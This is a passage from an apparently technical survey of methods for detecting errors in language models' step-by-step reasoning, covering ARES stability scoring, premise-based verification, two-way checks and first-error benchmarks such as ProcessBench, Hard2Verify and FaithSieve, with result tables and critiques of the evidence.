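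4. The program moves to the next step with the updated premises and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the solution ends.

A step's stability score is its average estimate over N runs. The program labels a step incorrect if its score falls below a threshold, which the researchers chose using labelled examples.

In the egg solution, a good entailment model would give 16 − 3 = 12 a probability near zero, so almost every run would drop step 2. That would leave the 12 in step 3 and the 8 in step 4 without a source. Step 5 uses neither number, so it would keep a high score. The premise-based rule gives the same labels, but ARES does not require a separate stage to identify each step's premises.

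ARES resembles recursive labelling in that each verdict affects the later prompts, but those prompts contain no written labels. ARES leaves out rejected claims, so the judge can't copy the word "incorrect" from them. A wrong rejection can still cause errors in later verdicts, because it removes a premise that later steps may need.

### The stability score

The exact score of step k averages over every set of earlier claims that a run could keep:

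```
score(k) = sum over all sets A of earlier claims of
           P(a run keeps exactly A) x E(A, step k)
```

E(A, step k) is the entailment model's estimate for step k given the premises in A. The probability of keeping exactly A is a product with one factor for each earlier claim:

```
                kept     dropped
base claim      p        1 - p
derived claim   E        1 - E
```

For a derived claim, E is its own estimate given the claims kept before it.

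The published formulas contain two errors. The paper writes the factor for a base claim as p^α × (1 − p)^α, where α is 1 for a kept claim and 0 for a dropped one. With p = 0.95, a kept claim would get a factor of 0.0475 and a dropped one a factor of 1. The second exponent should be 1 − α, as it is on DebugML, the research team's blog. The paper and the blog both leave out the factor 1 − E for a dropped step. The paper's algorithm has neither error, because it draws the random choices directly.

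Suppose the entailment model gives step 1 a probability of 0.4. It gives each later step 0.9 if the run kept the step before it and 0.1 if not. The scores are then

```
step 1:   0.4
step 2:   0.4  x 0.9 + 0.6  x 0.1 = 0.42
step 3:   0.42 x 0.9 + 0.58 x 0.1 = 0.436
```

A judge with a hard cut-off at 0.5 would drop step 1 and score step 2 at 0.1, then drop step 2 as well and score step 3 at 0.1. If the model had given step 1 a probability of 0.6, the same judge would have kept it and scored both later steps at 0.9. This modest change in the probability of step 1 therefore determines whether the judge keeps or drops every later step. With sampling, the same change moves the score of step 2 only from 0.42 to 0.58.

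Out of 1,000 runs, about 400 continue with step 1 among the premises and 600 continue without it, so the program carries both verdicts forward. This helps only if the model gives step 1 an intermediate probability. If it wrongly gives a sound step 1 a probability of 0.02, almost every run drops the step, and step 2 scores 0.116, hardly better than with the cut-off. ARES also never reassesses step 1 based on later steps.

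The scores in the example rise from 0.4 towards 0.5, although no later step corrects step 1. A threshold of 0.41 would reject step 1 and accept the two steps that depend on it. The scores rise because the model gives 0.1 to a step whose premise is missing. If it gave zero, the scores for steps 2 and 3 would fall to 0.36 and 0.324.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses a similar recursion with just two states, good and bad. Its trained scorer estimates the probability that each step will turn a good state bad and the probability that it will turn a bad state good. In the example above, both would be 0.1 from step 2 onwards. *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought*, by Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues, also treats correctness as a hidden state that carries over from step to step. A program can calculate the result exactly when there are only two states. ARES has to sample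 because its premises can be any subset of the earlier claims. With ten base claims, the tenth step has 19 claims before it and 2^19 = 524,288 possible sets of premises.

### How many runs are enough

The number of runs comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. For one step, the chance of an error of e or more is at most 2 × exp(−2Ne²). For m steps, the chance that any of them is so far off is at most m times as large. Requiring this to be no more than d gives

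```
2m x exp(-2 N e^2) <= d
N >= log(2m / d) / (2 e^2)
```

where log is the natural logarithm. With m = 10, e = 0.1 and d = 0.1, this is log(200) / 0.02, or 265 runs after rounding up. With at least 90% probability, all ten estimated scores are then within 0.1 of the exact ones. Longer solutions cost little extra precision, since 50 steps need only 346 runs, but halving e takes four times as many. The bound on DebugML omits m and therefore covers just one step, for which 150 runs are enough.

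Without reusing answers, 265 runs over ten steps would take 2,650 calls to the entailment model, compared with ten for judging each step separately. The program makes fewer calls because it reuses an answer whenever the same premises and step come up again. It made 3% of the theoretical number of calls on five-step logic chains and 31% on DeltaBench, a collection of long chains of thought.

You et al. also tried a tolerance of e = 0.4, which takes 17 runs for a ten-step solution. Accuracy on their planted errors hardly changed, but the F1 score they used fell from 0.640 to 0.595 on PRMBench and from 0.708 to 0.687 on DeltaBench.

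### Removing a rule

The logic chains come from ClaimTrees, a synthetic dataset with rules such as "VD → H3", meaning that anyone who has VD can derive H3. A program builds a chain of such rules, shuffles them and removes one. The solution uses the missing rule anyway, and every step from that point on counts as unsound. The symbols mean nothing, so a judge can't rely on general knowledge.

In one chain, the problem supplies D8 and rules that lead from there to AZ, but no rule from AZ to SG. These are the scores for four of the steps:

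| Step | ARES | One-shot | All previous claims | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Use VD → H3 to derive H3 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Sound |
| 6. Use H3 → AZ to derive AZ | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Sound |
| 7. Use AZ → SG to derive SG | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Unsound |
| 8. Use SG → C6 to derive C6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Unsound |

The third column of scores comes from separate judging, in which the entailment model treats all earlier steps as true. Every method catches the invented rule in step 7. Step 8 applies a real rule to SG, which the chain never validly derived. A judge that accepts step 7 as a premise also accepts step 8, because step 7 supplies SG, but ARES has already dropped step 7 and so lacks SG as a premise.

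The two sound steps score below 1 partly because ARES sometimes drops base claims. Step 5 depends on six of them, the fact D8 and five rules, and ARES keeps all six in only 0.95^6 = 74% of runs. Dropping claims matters more in longer chains. With 30 steps, F1 rose from 0.929 to 0.971 when ARES kept every base claim.

You et al. report macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for sound steps and one for unsound steps, each combining precision and recall. If half of the steps are sound, a judge that approves every step scores 0.33. On ClaimTrees as a whole, using GPT-4o-mini, ARES scored 0.903, one-shot judging 0.628 and judging from all previous claims 0.491.

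The gap grows with the length of the chain. The ARES rows in this table are for runs that keep every base claim.

| Procedure | 5 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES, graded estimates | 0.873 | 0.978 | 0.971 | 0.890 |
| ARES, yes-or-no estimates | 0.891 | 0.963 | 0.969 | 0.886 |
| One-shot | 0.803 | 0.586 | 0.482 | 0.385 |
| All previous claims | 0.673 | 0.440 | 0.387 | 0.340 |

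In the second row, the model answers only yes or no and the program keeps every base claim, so all runs are identical. ARES then becomes a judge with a hard cut-off, and it does about as well as the version that samples. On ClaimTrees, the benefit therefore comes from removing rejected claims from the prompt, and averaging over many runs adds almost nothing. You and colleagues note that this could change where entailment is more ambiguous.

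### A different question or a worse answer

Part of the gap reflects the rule behind the reference labels. Suppose a 50-step chain first goes wrong at step 26, and the labels mark the first 25 steps as sound and the last 25 as unsound. A judge that assesses each inference perfectly, taking the earlier steps as true, would reject only step 26. Its F1 score would be 0.68 for sound steps and 0.08 for unsound ones, an average of 0.38. The method that judges each step from all previous claims scored 0.340, not far below this. It mostly checks whether each step follows from the ones before it, which is different from what the labels record, so a low score here doesn't mean that it does this check badly.

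A control experiment supports this reading. You et al. inserted steps that used non-existent rules but that no later step relied on. ARES, one-shot judging and judging from all previous claims all scored at least 0.96. GPT-4o-mini could evidently spot an invented rule with any of the three procedures, and their scores differed only when later steps built on the mistake.

In one-shot judging, the model also sometimes returned more or fewer scores than there were steps. This could lower its results on long chains even if it could judge the steps correctly.

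You et al. also conclude that depth hurts the other methods more than irrelevant material does, but the evidence is thin. One-shot judging scored 0.875 on chains with three sources and a depth of three, 0.796 when only the depth rose to five, and 0.770 when only the number of sources rose to five. With five sources and a depth of five, it scored 0.881, its best result. The standard deviations were between 0.04 and 0.20.

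### Removing an ingredient

CaptainCookRecipes replaces the abstract rules with cooking instructions. Each base claim states either that an ingredient is available or which actions must come before another action. The program removes one ingredient, so every step that needs it becomes unsound, as do the steps that depend on those.

One omelette recipe lacks cilantro. Without it the cook can't finish the egg mixture, which the recipe requires before heating the oil, so 12 of the 16 steps are unsound. One-shot judging accepted all 16. Judging each step from all previous claims rejected four of the 12 unsound steps but accepted every step from cooking the tomatoes onwards. ARES labelled every step correctly, with scores of at least 0.80 for the sound steps and at most 0.35 for the others.

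The scores in this example also rise slightly, as in the worked calculation. Cooking the tomatoes scored 0.01, but the next step, scooping them from the pan, scored 0.21. Runs that kept the cooking step can account for at most 0.01 of that. The remaining 0.20 must come from runs in which the model didn't have the premise it needed, and 0.2 is the value for "Unlikely".

Across the whole dataset, ARES scored 0.633 with GPT-4o-mini, well below its result on ClaimTrees. DebugML attributes this to the fuzzier logic of cooking. Ordinary knowledge may also lower the score, because a model can accept that cooked tomatoes can leave a pan even when the premises don't allow it.

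### Smaller gains on other collections and with other models

You et al. ran the same comparison on PRMBench and DeltaBench, and repeated everything with Qwen3 4B. The last column shows the results for judging each step from the problem statement alone.

| Model | Dataset | ARES | One-shot | All previous claims | Problem only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | ClaimTrees | 0.903 | 0.628 | 0.491 | 0.619 |
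| | CaptainCookRecipes | 0.633 | 0.530 | 0.428 | 0.589 |
| | PRMBench | 0.640 | 0.643 | 0.596 | 0.484 |
| | DeltaBench | 0.708 | 0.381 | 0.699 | 0.594 |
| Qwen3 4B | ClaimTrees | 0.723 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.521 |
| | CaptainCookRecipes | 0.517 | 0.366 | 0.384 | 0.367 |
| | PRMBench | 0.636 | 0.675 | 0.641 | 0.530 |
| | DeltaBench | 0.498 | 0.494 | 0.506 | 0.579 |

With GPT-4o-mini, ARES leads the best alternative by 0.275 on ClaimTrees and 0.044 on the recipes. On DeltaBench it leads by 0.009, and on PRMBench one-shot judging is ahead by 0.003. These last two differences are smaller than the variation between test splits. The paper's headline gain of 8.2 points is an average over all four datasets, so it comes mostly from ClaimTrees.

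The result for one-shot judging on DeltaBench is uncertain. The paper's table gives 0.381, but DebugML describes one-shot judging as matching ARES there.

The labels may explain why ARES gains so little on these two collections. According to DebugML, DeltaBench marks the first error reliably but doesn't consistently label the steps that inherit it as unsound. When it labels such a step correct, ARES loses credit for rejecting it. PRMBench has shorter chains, of about ten claims, and fewer errors that a judge can detect only by combining several premises. You and colleagues add that errors don't spread far in naturally occurring data, which leaves ARES little to correct.

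Qwen3 4B often accepted claims that didn't follow. Dropping rejected claims can't help much if the model rejects too few of them. With this model, ARES came first only on ClaimTrees. On the recipes, a method that looks for contradictions between pairs of steps scored higher than ARES, at 0.601.

The researchers also used a process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, as the entailment model. On ten-step ClaimTrees chains, it scored 0.594 by itself and 0.733 inside ARES. It scored 0.715 when given every previous claim, so most of the improvement came from how the program presented the steps. On PRMBench, it scored slightly higher by itself (0.749) than inside ARES (0.736).

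#### Choosing between two solutions

In a separate test, a program compared an original PRMBench solution with a version containing an inserted error and picked the one with the higher score.

| Score used | ARES | One-shot | All previous claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final step only | 0.660 | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| Average of all steps | 0.730 | 0.570 | 0.790 |

ARES looks far better on the final-step score, but the 0.240 it is compared with is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so lack of skill alone can't explain it. Ties are a likely explanation. If a judge gives the last step 1.00 in both versions, the test may count the tie as a failure. ARES seldom produces exact ties because it averages many runs.

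With the average score, judging from all previous claims performs better. The standard errors suggest that the test used about 100 pairs, too few to distinguish 0.790 from 0.730. So a program that can use every step's score may gain nothing from ARES in this task.

### Errors that more runs can't remove

The bound limits only sampling error. It guarantees that the estimated score is close to the score that infinitely many runs with the same entailment model would give. If that model assigns 0.9 to an invalid step, more runs bring the estimate closer to the wrong value. You and colleagues call their guarantee relative to the entailment model for this reason, and warn that a poorly calibrated model can make the scores unreliable.

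One such fault is a tendency to fill in missing premises. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a proof step that concludes a system is "controlled" because it is operational and has dispensers. A rule in the problem allows this conclusion, but the step didn't cite it. A formal verifier rejected the step, while the evaluators that used language models accepted it. An entailment model with this fault would undermine ARES, which depends on estimates falling when a needed premise is absent.

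False alarms matter too. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, measured them with three newer judges. They took 450 flawless solutions from PRM800K and had a language model rewrite one middle step so that it no longer followed. They left the later steps alone, so the error didn't spread. Given the preceding steps and told which step to assess, the judges behaved as follows:

| Judge | Faulty steps rejected | Sound steps rejected |
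|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% |

The median solution had 13 steps. If o4-mini had an independent 10.4% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound step, it would accept all 13 steps of a sound solution 24% of the time (0.896^13). In ARES, wrongly rejecting one step could also cause the steps that depend on it to be rejected.

The task was no easier for these judges when they read the whole solution at once. When they had to find the faulty step themselves, they named the right one in 55.8% to 68.0% of cases and reported errors in 40.4% to 54.9% of solutions that had none.

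#### A guarantee about the errors themselves

Labelled examples make a different guarantee possible. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, start from any method that gives each step a risk score. Their procedure keeps the steps from the beginning of a solution up to the first one whose risk exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it uses n solutions with known errors and picks the highest value that satisfies

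```
(1 + number of kept beginnings that contain an error) / (n + 1) <= a
```

With 99 labelled solutions and a = 0.05, the procedure allows an error in at most four of the kept beginnings. The chance that it keeps an error in a new solution is then at most 5%.

This holds even if the risk scores are poor, since a bad scorer only makes the kept beginnings shorter. In one arithmetic problem, someone loses 8 cards and buys 14. The third step added the 14 to the original total without subtracting the 8. Its risk score of 0.473 was above the threshold of 0.156, so the procedure kept only the first two steps. A model that continued from there reached the correct total.

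The guarantee holds only if the new solution comes from the same kind of source as the labelled ones, and "error" means whatever the annotators marked. The 5% is an average over many solutions and sets of labelled examples, so it doesn't apply to each solution individually. ARES needs labelled examples for its threshold but not for its bound. A program could combine the two methods by turning low stability scores into high risk scores.

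#### Mistakes that come to light later

Removing a rule also creates an unusually visible error, because a judge can find it by comparing the step that uses the missing rule with the problem. Other mistakes look harmless at first. A solver might assume that an unknown quantity is a whole number, and this may cause trouble only when a later step finds that the quantity is 2.5.

ARES can't use that later step as evidence, because You and colleagues require that later steps not affect the verdict on earlier ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, regard this restriction as a weakness, because the first step that a forward-only judge rejects may merely expose an earlier mistake.

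Wang and colleagues' method therefore checks each step in both directions. The forward check tests whether the step follows from the accepted steps before it, and the second check tests whether it gives a valid basis for the next step. If a step passes the forward check but fails the second, the method breaks that step and its successor into smaller pieces and checks again. If the failure persists, the error could be in either step or an earlier one, so a final stage compares the possible origins. They prove that no rule restricted to forward checks can find every such mismatch, because two solutions can have the same forward-check results when only one of them contains a step that doesn't support the next.

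## Tests on solutions that models wrote themselves

When a model makes its own mistakes, someone has to find them before they can be used in a test, whereas the location of a planted error is already known. Most datasets of such natural errors record only the first error in each solution. Language models were bad at finding that first error in 2023 and have improved a great deal since, though unevenly.

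### BIG-Bench Mistake

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) released BIG-Bench Mistake with their paper *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. It contains 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking objects that change places, logical deduction, arithmetic and closing brackets in the right order. Spotting a mistake takes patience but no expertise. In one solution, PaLM 2 is sorting four words and omits "hypochlorite" in its fourth step, but its final answer includes the word and is correct. For every kind of puzzle except the brackets, at least three people marked the first mistake in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program labelled most of the bracket solutions.

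The researchers compared three prompts. The first shows the judge the whole solution and asks for the number of the first wrong step. The second asks for a yes or no on each step in a separate call, and the first "no" gives the position. The judge sees the solution up to that step but none of its earlier verdicts, so this is separate judging, not recursive labelling. The third prompt is like the second but has the judge reason before each verdict. GPT-4 did best of the five models, with these percentages of right answers:

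| Task | Whole solution | Each step | Each step, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 44.3 | 34.0 |
| Tracking objects | 62.3 | 65.3 | 90.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 67.7 | 10.3 |
| Arithmetic | 44.0 | 42.7 | 41.0 |
| Brackets | 17.1 | 44.3 | 41.0 |
| Average | 39.8 | 52.9 | 43.4 |

No other model scored above 52.9% with any prompt. Judging step by step helped GPT-4 most on logical deduction and brackets, but did not help it on arithmetic. The best and worst scores in the table both came from reasoning before each verdict.

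Across the models, accuracy on solutions without mistakes fell from the first prompt to the third. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra piece of output gives a model another chance to report a mistake that isn't there. This drop barely affects the averages in the table because most of the solutions contain a mistake, including 294 of the 300 in the logical deduction set.

The collapse on logical deduction had the opposite cause. Reasoning before judging apparently led GPT-4 to accept solutions with wrong answers. The researchers also used each judge's verdicts to predict whether the final answer was wrong, and scored the predictions with a weighted F1. Calling every answer wrong would score 78. On logical deduction, GPT-4 scored 83.4 when it judged steps directly and 24.0 when it reasoned first. It could score that low only if it found no fault in at least about four-fifths of the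 solutions with wrong answers.

Models trained to reason before they answer do far better. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reran the test, and OpenAI's o3 averaged 83.7%, with scores ranging from 64.3% on word sorting to 92.0% on tracking objects. The paper compares this with GPT-4's whole-solution scores, which makes the improvement look larger than a comparison with GPT-4's best prompt would. The gain over that prompt is still 31 points.

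On word sorting, a Qwen3 reasoning model with this training scored 50.8%, while a version of the same model without it scored 2.8%. On arithmetic the two were nearly equal, at 76.4% and 76.0%. A reasoning model can still be a poor judge. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored only 25.0% on logical deduction, lower than GPT-4's score when given the whole solution.

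### First-error scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer models now beat much larger old ones on ProcessBench. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a first-error F1 of 58.6 for Llama 3.3 70B and 65.9 for Qwen3 8B, which has about a ninth of the parameters. Qwen's advantage comes from the hard problems. Llama located the first error in 68.6% of flawed GSM8K solutions but in only 29.0% of flawed solutions in one olympiad-level set, where it accepted 88.0% of the error-free ones. Qwen located the first error in 54.6% and 53.8% of flawed solutions, respectively. A prompt that told Qwen to be more critical raised its overall F1 to 69.9.

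The solutions in ProcessBench come from models of 2024 and earlier. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, built from answers by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems, most of which ask for a proof. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. They rejected any step that contained a mistake, relied on one, or had too little justification. By this standard, only four of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were flawless.

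The researchers obtained the first-error position in two ways. They asked the judge for it directly, as ProcessBench does, or they asked for a label on every step and took the first step labelled "incorrect". The table gives the F1 score for eight of the 23 judges they compared.

| Judge | Asked for the position | Asked for all labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| o3 | 57.3 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 62.8 |
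| gpt-oss-20B | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.3 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.5 | 7.3 |

Asking judges to label every step raised the scores of 12 judges and lowered those of 11, and the strongest judges tended to gain. Pandit and colleagues think that having to label each step makes a judge examine it more closely, which helps only a judge that can assess it.

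The weak judges failed by approving nearly everything. Llama's score of 2.5 corresponds to passing about 98% of sound solutions and finding about 1% of first errors. The same model scores respectably on ProcessBench, so a good score on easier solutions is little evidence that a judge will be useful on hard ones. More reasoning helps here too. gpt-oss-120B's F1 for individual step labels rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest.

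The newest results are for judge models from the first half of 2026. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts find the first error in proofs that GPT-4o, an older model, wrote for 350 olympiad problems and 200 problems from university courses. Each judge read a whole proof and either named the first wrong step or marked the proof correct.

| Judge | Olympiad: sound or flawed | Olympiad: position | University: position |
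|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 72.3% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 71.7% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 70.9% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 71.1% | 48.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.0% | 53.7% | 61.0% |

The first column measures whether the judge correctly told sound proofs from flawed ones, while the other two also require it to identify the right step. In 16% of the olympiad proofs, GPT-5.4 noticed that something was wrong but pointed to the wrong step. Locating an error is now harder than detecting one, at least for the strongest of these judges, though newer models may have narrowed the gap.

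One reason for the gap is that a written step often contains several inferences. FaithSieve splits each step into smaller inferences, picks out the suspicious ones and translates some of them into Lean. It uses Lean's result only if a model confirms that the translation means the same as the original, since a proof of a different claim wouldn't verify the step. This raised accuracy on the olympiad proofs from 72.3% to 81.4% with GPT-5.4, and from 53.7% to 74.0% with Qwen3.5-9B. Without the translation check, GPT-5.4 scored 70.9%, slightly worse than without FaithSieve. Qwen3.5-9B got most of its gain without Lean, reaching 71.1% by judging the smaller inferences in ordinary language.

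*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) reports that on DeltaBench's long chains of thought, where ARES gained little, o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking often treated a solution as correct without examining it thoroughly. GPT-4o did this less. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) found that judges struggled to locate the first error in students' work even when given a reference solution. Having a model first write a corrected version close to the student's own helped, perhaps because two solutions that take different routes are hard to compare line by line.

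*CatchBench* (2026) tests how well judges locate failures in the records of AI agents, which carry out tasks through many actions. GPT-5.5's first choice was right in 45.2% of cases, compared with 11.9% for random guessing. Gemini scored 35.7% when it read the whole record at once and 34.1% when it went step by step. The uncertainty range for that 1.6-point difference is −9.5 to +12.7 points, so the test doesn't show which procedure is better.

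These first-error scores cannot show whether errors spread through the labels. A judge that rejects one step and then wrongly rejects the next six gets the same score as one that labels those six correctly. Detecting the difference requires reference labels for the later steps.

### Showing the judge only the premises

A judge that sees the whole solution may lose track of what each step relies on. In 2023, Ling, Fang and colleagues, in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed to show it one step at a time, together with only the facts that the step uses. They had the solver write in a format called Natural Program, which numbers the facts in the problem and makes every step cite its premises. The egg solution, without the stray step about the price, would look like this:

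```
#1  The ducks lay 16 eggs a day.
#2  She eats three for breakfast.
#3  She bakes with four.
#4  She sells the rest at $2 each.
#5  How much does she earn a day?
#6  (by #1 #2)     16 - 3 = 12 eggs remain.
#7  (by #3 #6)     12 - 4 = 8 eggs remain.
#8  (by #4 #5 #7)  Final step: she earns 8 x 2 = $16.
```

To check #7, the program sends the judge only #3, #6 and #7. A good judge accepts #7, since 8 follows from 12 and 4. The judge should reject #6, and one rejected step is enough to fail the solution.

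The researchers tested ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, on 50 sound and 50 flawed solutions for each of six tasks.

| What the judge sees | Worked examples | Sound passed | Flawed caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution, ordinary format | 2 | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step with everything before it | 1 | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step with its cited premises | 1 | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| One step with its cited premises | 0 | 75% | 31% | 53% |

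The second and third rows give the fairest comparison because they differ only in what surrounds the step. Removing the irrelevant material added 12 points. But without a worked example of checking, the judge's advantage over the whole-solution prompt almost vanished.

The method caught only 6% of flawed solutions when the task was to join the last letters of several words. Ling and colleagues suggest this is because each step depends on all the earlier ones, so there is little to remove.

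The method also relies on the solver to cite the right premises. In one solution, ChatGPT correctly calculated April's rainfall as 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches but cited only that April had 0.35 inches less than March, and left out March's total of 0.81 inches. The judge rejected the step. Ling and colleagues count the rejection as a success because the argument as written has a gap, but someone who wants to know whether 0.46 is right would call it a false alarm.

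### Finding the premises afterwards

Most solutions don't cite their premises, so Mukherjee and colleagues have a model identify them after the solution is finished. The model then checks each step against its premises, and a program follows the links between steps to mark inherited errors. Each step takes three calls to the model, one to list the premises, one to check the calculation and one to check the logic, so the five-step egg solution takes 15. The researchers also tried asking about every pair of steps separately, which takes many more calls for long solutions. This usually did worse, because the model began to include indirect premises, such as step 2 for step 4.

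Larger models were good at finding premises. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B found 97.6% of the premises, and 81.3% of those it listed were correct. Its step labels were 81.9% accurate with its own premises and 81.5% accurate with the reference premises, so most of the remaining mistakes must come from judging the steps.

#### The PERL collection

To test the procedure, the researchers built PERL, a collection based on four sets of mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the solutions, and for each set the researchers kept 50 with right answers and 50 with wrong ones. They also had GPT-4o insert mistakes into correct solutions and adjust the later steps to match, so that the errors would spread as natural ones do.

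OpenAI's o1-preview produced the reference labels by identifying the premises and then labelling each step. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with the premises in four and with the error labels in five, or about 7%. That error rate is tolerable for differences of 20 points or more, but it makes small differences hard to trust. The labels might also slightly favour the new procedure, because it also identifies the premises first.

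The table shows accuracy on GSM8K solutions with wrong answers. In the "full context" rows, the judge gets the problem, all steps so far and definitions of the labels, then picks a label.

| Judge | Sound steps | New errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, full context | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, full context | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
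| GPT-4o, premises | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The biggest gain by far is on inherited errors, and much of it comes from the program that follows the links between steps. In the full-context test, the judge starts each call without the results of earlier calls. To recognise step 4 of the egg solution as an inherited error, it has to find the faulty subtraction in step 2 again, trace it through step 3 and then label step 4 an error even though its own arithmetic is correct. In the premise-based procedure the judge doesn't have to do this, because the program has recorded that step 2 failed.

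A recursive judge could get the same information from its earlier labels. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test one, so their results don't show whether it is better to keep that information in a program or in a prompt. The gain on new errors, 14 points for Llama and seven for GPT-4o, is better evidence that hiding irrelevant steps helps, because the program doesn't affect it.

#### What the links pass on

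As the egg solution showed earlier, the program passes any wrong label on a premise to every step that depends on it. Wrong links do similar damage. If the model wrongly lists step 2 as a premise of step 5, the program labels the price of an egg an inherited error too. Mukherjee and colleagues consider an extra premise harmless because the judge can still verify the step. That holds while the judge is checking steps but not when the program follows the links.

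The combined effect was to lower Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on solutions with right answers from 91.9% to 65.4% on GSM8K, and from 90.6% to 51.0% on the harder MATH problems. In the earlier ten-step calculation, a false-alarm rate of 10% was enough to cause a loss of about this size.

On MATH, the small Llama model scored lower overall with the procedure (54.9%) than without it (60.2%). It was the only one of seven models whose score fell on any of the four sets. Qwen 2.5 7B, which is about the same size, gained between nine and 15 points on each set, partly because it had approved almost every step without the procedure. The larger models lost less accuracy on sound solutions, and on GSM8K GPT-4o's accuracy on them rose from 98.3% to 99.8%.

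#### Planted and natural errors

Every model was more accurate on the solutions with inserted mistakes than on those that were wrong to begin with. On GSM8K with full context, Llama 3.1 70B scored 77.0% on solutions with inserted mistakes and 58.4% on those that were already wrong. With premises, it scored 86.2% and 74.5%.

The planted and natural errors also come from different problems. GPT-4o inserted the planted errors into solutions that Llama 3.1 8B had got right, while the natural errors come from problems that Llama couldn't solve. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how hard the problems are. Either way, high accuracy on planted errors, such as those in the experiments with ProntoQA and ClaimTrees, probably overstates how well the same judge would do on a model's real mistakes.

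Later systems also check small, self-contained pieces. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* rewrites a whole proof as modules, checks each module and converts the reports back into labels for the original steps. The checker therefore reads far less text at once than the full proof, but the rewriting may introduce or repair mistakes.

### Errors that show only in the next step

Hiding everything but the premises also hides whatever comes later. Wang and colleagues argue that this can be the evidence a judge needs, because a step may look acceptable until the solver tries to build on it. Their method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), is the two-way check mentioned earlier. It works on blocks of one or more steps and gives each block two tests:

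```
incoming: do the problem and the accepted blocks support this block?
outgoing: is this block a valid basis for the next block?
```

PRO rejects a block that fails the incoming test and accepts one that passes both the incoming and outgoing tests. If a block passes the incoming test but fails the outgoing one, PRO splits it and the next block into smaller units and checks them again. Sometimes the failure disappears, because the original division had hidden an intermediate calculation. The last block passes the outgoing test automatically because no block follows it.

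PRO takes the first block with a confirmed problem as the place where the error became visible, then looks for its origin. A model reads the whole solution and proposes up to five candidate blocks, and the program makes sure that the block with the visible error is among them. For each candidate, the model writes a repaired version and runs the two tests on it. A repair that removes the inconsistency counts in favour of that candidate. The model then ranks the candidates using the repairs, their order and the position of the visible error.

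In one medical example, a solution about a boy with diabetes makes an unsupported causal claim in step 2 and mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells" in step 5. Beta cells produce insulin, not furosemide, which is a diuretic. A forward-only method marked step 5 as the error, while PRO picked step 2, which matches the reference. But it isn't obvious how the claim in step 2 would lead to the wrong word in step 5. These may be two separate mistakes, in which case PRO correctly identified the earlier one without tracing the later one back to it.

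#### The two theorems

Wang and colleagues compare two positions in a solution: the first block that fails the incoming test and the first block that fails either test. Their first theorem states that the second position is never later than the first and is sometimes earlier.

The two-way method never reports a later block than the forward-only method because it takes the minimum over a larger set, and adding numbers to a set can't raise its minimum. If the incoming test fails only at block 5 and the outgoing test fails at block 2, the forward-only method reports block 5 and the two-way method reports block 2.

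To prove that the position can be strictly earlier, the paper uses a solution in which every block passes the incoming test and one fails the outgoing test. But if passing the incoming test means that a block really follows from the problem and the accepted blocks, then every block in this solution is sound, and the "earlier" detection is a false alarm. This could happen with a correct version of the egg solution. Step 4 could fail the outgoing test, read literally, because the price in step 5 doesn't depend on the earnings in step 4. The outgoing test is useful only when the incoming test can let mistakes through, as it does when a language model applies it.

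The second theorem, mentioned earlier, is that the incoming results alone aren't always enough to determine the position that the two-way method reports. Both theorems concern where some test first fails, not where an error began, and the search for the origin has no guarantee.

#### Results

The main comparison used the 400 GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench. An appendix to the paper mentions two more subsets, but the published percentages fit a total of 400, with 207 flawed solutions and 193 sound ones. The table converts those percentages back into counts. Each cell gives the number of first errors located and the number of sound solutions passed. "Forward blocks" refers to Graph of Verification, a method that checks blocks in order.

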